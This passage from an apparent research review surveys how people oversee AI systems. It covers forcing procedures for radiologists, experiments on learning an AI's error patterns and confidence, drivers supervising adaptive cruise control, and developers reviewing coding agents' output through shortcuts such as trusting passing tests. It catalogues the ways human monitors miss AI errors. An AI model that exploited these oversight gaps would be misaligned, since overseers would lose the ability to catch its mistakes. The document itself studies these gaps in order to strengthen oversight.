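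Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations often fail partly because people get no feedback that would teach them when to believe an explanation. They re-analysed the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team and checked whether participants were told the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

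That is plausible, but the favourable estimate rests on only 24 results, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback after every case and did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations. In a meta-analysis, such a result could appear to favour combining explanations with feedback even though the explanations had contributed nothing.

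### Changing the procedure instead

If explanations so often shift people's criterion, it may be better to change how people work than to try to change their beliefs. A hospital could require the radiologist to record her own reading before she sees the tool's. The hospital would not have to interview anybody or revise an expert model after each release. The rule would also cover mistaken beliefs that no interviewer had discovered, and it would not depend on anyone reading and remembering an explanation.

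Researchers call such rules *cognitive forcing functions*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and rules that require a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. An AI suggested an answer and explained it, but in a quarter of the cases it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three versions that made them decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

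When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. With the three procedures, this fell to 48%, and the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. This is a large improvement, but people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same cases.

The procedures did not raise overall accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so people must have done slightly worse in those cases, scoring about 67% with the procedures and 72% without. People may have become better at judging the AI's suggestions, but they also became more reluctant to accept them. With a more reliable AI, this reluctance could cause more mistakes than it prevented.

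People also found the system more complex when they had to work this way. Those who enjoy effortful thinking liked and trusted it less, although they benefited most on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute. They and other participants gained about equally at picking out the ingredient alone. The benefit may not carry over to other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing procedures did not reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations.

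A designer could also ask people to decide first and then use their answer to choose the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in the exercise experiment, using explanations that made a comparison with the person's own earlier choice. Neither learning nor accuracy differed significantly from when the comparison was with a predicted choice. But people who had to decide first felt less competent and less free in their decisions.

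Another approach is to make outputs easy to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people that fit this view. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task. This would partly explain why links to good sources helped people more than a paragraph of reasons did.

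Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no explanation makes the output easy to check. When the radiologist's tool flags a bleed, for example, it can mark the place for her to check. When it reports a scan as clear, there is nothing to mark, and she can check only by reading the whole scan. An explanation of the output therefore makes it no easier for her to catch a missed bleed, the error she most needs to catch.

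A hospital could choose never to show the radiologist the tool's answer. The radiologist and the tool would judge each scan separately, and a fixed rule would combine their judgments. Berger and colleagues compared such a method with explained advice in *Beyond AI advice* and concluded that combining independent judgments improves accuracy. They also considered how many people each decision requires, and a hospital short of radiologists might not have enough.

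Deciding before she sees the tool's result would not make the radiologist's false belief harmless either. She might still only glance at the base of the skull, expecting the tool to catch anything she missed. Reading every scan fully first would also take up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest imposing such procedures only on cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For her, that would mean the base of the skull, and she would be more likely to comply if she knew that her corrections had not changed the tool.

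## Studies of people who learn a system by supervising it

Overseers also learn about an AI system by working with it, so they need explanations only for the mistaken beliefs that a few weeks of practice wouldn't correct. In experiments where people find out immediately whether an AI was right, they soon learn to allow for its common and regular errors. But drivers who supervise cruise control learn little about failures they never encounter, and they tend to forget warnings about those failures.

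The radiologist had learned from experience where her tool fails. She saw no sign that her corrections left the tool unchanged, and once she stopped looking closely at the base of the skull, she no longer saw the misses that could have shown her she was wrong.

### Finding the pattern in an AI's errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, had online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the worker could accept that verdict or press a button to compute the right answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin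 was wrong.

The workers learned simple patterns, but they lost money while doing so. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and stopped accepting Marvin's verdicts on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to avoid those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then acted as though colour did not matter. Telling her "Marvin is wrong about small circles" might have prevented most of these losses. Workers earned less when the pattern had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and generally when the objects had more features.

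Workers found irregular errors harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about most objects of one kind and never about the others, their decisions improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of one kind and 15% of everything else, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action at any given point. But they also had less to gain from learning the pattern in that version. Accepting Marvin's verdict on the objects it usually got right earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it made no errors on them, so some workers may have noticed the pattern and still preferred the button.

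The experiment's results probably overstate how well people learn. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. Some of the workers they removed may have tried and failed to find the pattern.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people's mental models of an AI remained incomplete, particularly of its different strengths and weaknesses. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

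### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Many AI systems state how confident they are, and many are systematically too confident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately shown whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue.

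The AI was right half the time. Each person saw one of four versions for 50 rounds. The typical confidence figures below are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
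| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and did not just become more or less willing to accept answers. In the standard version, they accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones at first, and 90% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones by the end. This raised *d′*, a measure of how well they told the two apart, from about 0.6 to 2.2.

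Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two numbers for each person. One is *b*, the person's general trust in the AI, and the other is *w*, how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the person puts the chance that it is right at *v*, where

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each round, the person learns the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

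*b* ← *b* + *α*(*g* − *v*) and *w* ← *w* + *β*(*g* − *v*) log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The learning rates *α* and *β* differ between people, and between rounds where the AI was right and rounds where it was wrong.

On average, people began with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence, and 89% of the time when it stated 90%. Suppose both learning rates are 0.2, a figure invented for this example, and the AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. After this one mistake, *b* falls to 0.42 and *w* to 0.30, and the next time the AI states 90%, the person expects it to be right only 75% of the time, down from 89%. The fitted model matched people's decisions in 75% of rounds.

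In the reversed version, 44% of people failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other versions. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right in more than 60% of the last 20 rounds. Someone who guessed in every round would have about a 13% chance of passing, so the true share who failed to learn in the reversed version was probably a little higher than 44%.

Li and Steyvers describe the people who failed as resistant to changing their beliefs, but the paper's own estimates suggest that these people partly changed them. Their *w* started positive, like everyone else's, and ended at 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not realised that it was a bad one. Telling them that this AI is usually right when it sounds unsure might have helped, though the experiment did not test this.

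The conditions were also unusually good for learning, because half the AI's answers were wrong and people got feedback after every answer. In the skin-lesion study, by contrast, people never found out which predictions were right, and their calibration did not improve. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback, and that they tested people in only one session. A radiologist may learn that a scan contained a bleed only if the patient comes back, and by then she may not connect the bleed with the tool.

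### Drivers and adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can miss a motorcycle or a stopped car, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to brake. Researchers have followed drivers supervising the system over weeks and months, but none of the experiments with explanations of AI followed people for that long.

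Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how much the first description a driver reads of the system matters. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the experiment. Three groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the same cruise control, then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

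The participants also worked on a visual side task while driving. The researchers reasoned that a driver who expects trouble will pay less attention to the side task, so they measured watchfulness by how fast participants worked on it.

| Description | Trust and acceptance | Watchfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers slowed down on the side task when a known problem might arise |
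| Left out the system's problems | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers became watchful only after meeting a problem |
| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Watchfulness had fallen by the second drive |

With practice, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed drivers, so experience corrected many mistaken beliefs without further explanation. But drivers who had read the idealised description learned of each problem only by encountering it unprepared, which on a real road could result in a crash.

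Warnings about problems that never occurred tended to fade from drivers' mental models. This made the models more accurate in the simulator, because the warnings were false. But a driver cannot tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare problem, since both are followed by many uneventful trips.

People seem to forget true warnings in the same way. In Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues' *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove a real car over the same route ten times in two months. According to the thesis, most of the learning happened on the first drive, and learning and trust had levelled off after the fifth, about three and a half hours of driving in total. Limitations that the drivers had read about but not experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. The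 sample was small, and repeating one route would have made it easy to forget limitations that did not come up on it.

The thesis recommends reminding drivers of the limitations from time to time, for instance on the dashboard display. It also concludes that in the long run, the more information drivers get, the better. This conclusion is based on trust and acceptance, which recovered even in drivers who had read false warnings. That recovery doesn't show that drivers will remember a long list of limitations, and the fading suggests they won't.

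### Whether knowing more makes drivers react sooner

In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) asked whether drivers who understand cruise control better also drive more safely with it. They worked with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Applicants answered four questions about cruise control. The researchers put those with zero or one correct answer in a "weak" group and those with three or four in a "strong" group, and excluded those with two.

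The researchers then widened the difference. The weak group learned only how to operate the system. The strong group also learned what it can and cannot do, with diagrams, and got fuller answers to their questions during a practice drive. One answer was that the radar detects only what is directly ahead. This is a structural fact, but it bears on several decisions at once, unlike most of the facts about radon. A driver who knows this can work out that the car may not react to a vehicle near the edge of the lane or around a bend. Before the main drive, the strong group scored 93% on a test about the system and the weak group scored 66%.

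In three simulator events, the cruise control did not react to a hazard: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a vehicle that had drifted to one side of the lane. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary, among drivers who switched the system off, those in the strong group did so sooner in all three events and kept a safer distance. The motorcycle was the only hazard for which the strong group was more likely than the weak group to switch the system off. The weak group had more collisions, though there were few overall.

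According to the summary, a modest amount of information was enough to produce large differences between the groups. The study cannot show this, because the groups already differed before the teaching. People who know a lot about cruise control may also be more careful drivers or have used it more. To measure the teaching's effect, the researchers would have had to assign it at random among people with the same initial score.

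*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with the system, testing them six times over about six months.

| Average score | At the start | After 8 weeks | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| What it cannot do | 57.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
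| Confidence in own answers | 70.6% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

Owners already knew what the system does. They learned a little about its limitations in the first two months and almost nothing after that, and the overall gain was not quite statistically significant. Their confidence rose much more clearly and was still rising when the study ended.

Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, 12 of the 37, had low scores but high confidence, although a press release from the motoring organisation AAA (2022) described a "small, overconfident group". On average, these 12 owners' confidence had risen by about 18 points while their scores had fallen by about four. The fall in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group chosen for low final scores will tend to show a decline even if everyone's scores vary only by chance.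 This selection effect does not apply to the rise in average confidence across the whole sample.

At the end, 27 of the owners drove through the same simulator events as in the earlier study. They knew more than that study's weak group and less than its strong group. They reacted to the motorcycle more slowly than the strong group, so six months of ownership had not made up for the difference on this hazard. They reacted about as quickly as the strong group to the vehicle at the side of the lane, and did not differ significantly from either group on the roadworks.

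Among the owners, test scores did not predict how soon they reacted. With only 27 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The earlier study did find a relationship, but it had excluded people with middling knowledge, which makes a relationship look stronger. In its summary of the owners' study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety recommends that training concentrate on the system's limitations. The scores support this, since owners had little left to learn about what the system does.

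*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared how 26 drivers, both users and non-users of the system, reacted when it failed. The users' mental models influenced their reactions, but drivers' trust in the system did not. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of trust, but the result is another reason not to judge an explanation by a trust questionnaire.

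### Developers who oversee coding agents

Few researchers have studied how people oversee AI agents in their ordinary work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used coding agents every day. The interviewer let the developers define oversight themselves and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

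Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They seldom watched an agent work, perhaps because it finished these small pieces so quickly. Most of what they called oversight was reviewing the finished code.

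For that review, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb:

| Rule of thumb | What developers did |
|---|---|
| The plan shows how the agent worked | Checked the plan and skipped the steps in between |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Read the test results in place of the code |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Skimmed summaries, file lists or the names of functions |
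| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accepted code that used tools they did not know |

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code looked fine, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if the agents agreed. That is sensible if the agents make different mistakes, but agents built on similar models may well make the same ones.

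The second rule resembles the invented coding-agent example, in which some reviewers believed that a pass meant the code had passed the team's own tests. But several of the developers said that the rule works only if the tests are good, and one said that people must review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Explaining what a passing test proves would tell these developers something they already know, since they read test results because it is quicker than reading the code.

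Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the rules as necessary adaptations to the work, and their interviews show why developers need shortcuts. Agents produce a lot of code, which developers understand less well than code they wrote themselves. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixes one fault, it may alter other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. If an agent goes wrong halfway through a task, correcting it often fails, and the developer has to start over. Developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

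Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews may understate how hard it is to oversee an agent that works for hours.

### When agents produce more than people can follow

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will get worse. Agents produce plans, reasoning traces, tool commands and messages to other agents faster than a person can review them. They also ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

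Mitchell and colleagues add Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work themselves and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. If the same holds for AI, experience would make some overseers worse at their job. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may use people's approvals to train agents, in which case tired overseers who approve whatever sounds fluent would reward agents for sounding fluent.

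This argument draws on many sources but is not a study of overseers over time. Its evidence on developers comes partly from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this paper. Some of its other evidence concerns people who use AI for other purposes, such as writing essays. The worry about lost skill is plausible, but showing how fast it happens would require testing the same overseers repeatedly.

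Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions, which are harder to assess than a page of search results, and that agents change faster than people can adapt. Li and Steyvers's results give the objection some support, since most people adapted to an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. But that AI never changed, and people always learned whether it had been right.

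### What observation at work leaves open

Laboratory experiments usually remove the pressures that the developers described. Participants have one task and enough time, and they often find out the right answer. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. An explanation that works in a laboratory may fail when a reviewer has 40 changes waiting.

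Interviews and observation cannot isolate the effect of a belief, though. Suppose two reviewers approve a faulty change because its tests passed. One believes that passing tests prove the code correct, while the other knows they don't but is short of time. An observer would see the same behaviour from both. An explanation could help the first reviewer, but the second needs more time or fewer changes to review.

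To separate these causes, a company could randomly assign its reviewers to get an explanation, a lighter workload, both, or neither, and then count the faulty changes each group approved. If the explanation helped only reviewers with a lighter workload, the company would need to provide both. It would also need a way to find faults that everyone missed, such as a second, slower review of a random sample of changes.

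### Failures too rare to learn from experience

Experience is a poor teacher of rare failures for a simple reason. Let *f* be the share of cases in which a certain failure occurs, and *q* the chance that the overseer finds out when it does. The chance that she has learned of no such failure after *n* cases is

(1 − *fq*)ⁿ.

Suppose the radiologist's tool misses a certain kind of bleed in one scan in 500, and radiologists find out about only one in five of these misses. After 1,000 scans each, about 67% of radiologists ((1 − 0.0004)¹⁰⁰⁰) would not have learned of any misses, and most of them would probably have become more confident in the tool.

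A department of 20 radiologists, however, would have read 20,000 scans and learned of about eight misses, so somebody there probably knows about the failure. An explanation can tell colleagues who would otherwise learn of it only after a missed bleed in their own scans. The vendor can pool the experience of many hospitals in the same way if they report what they find.

The driving studies suggest that the effect of a single warning will not last. One possible reason is that people expect the failure to be more frequent than it is. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure that a warning about a type of AI miss is true, and then reads 100 scans without finding one. If she had expected one detectable miss in 50 scans, Bayes' rule would lower her belief in the warning to about 54%. If she had learned from the warning to expect one in 500, her belief would fall only to 88%. A warning about a rare failure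 should therefore include how rare it is and that a long run without one is normal. This is a prediction from theory, and the drivers may instead have forgotten the warning because they had no occasion to use it.

An organisation can also give overseers the missing experience. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether people catch them, and having people regularly do the work without AI. With planted errors, a radiologist could encounter within a month a failure that she might otherwise not see for years, and get immediate feedback. The hospital could also check whether its explanation still affects what she does. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. If the planted errors are all of one kind, overseers may also learn to look only for that kind.

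New versions of a system fail in ways that nobody has experienced before. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an update made an AI more accurate, but people working with it did worse because the new version made errors in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. A vendor's release notes could therefore list the kinds of scan the new version reads less well than the old one, even if it is better overall.
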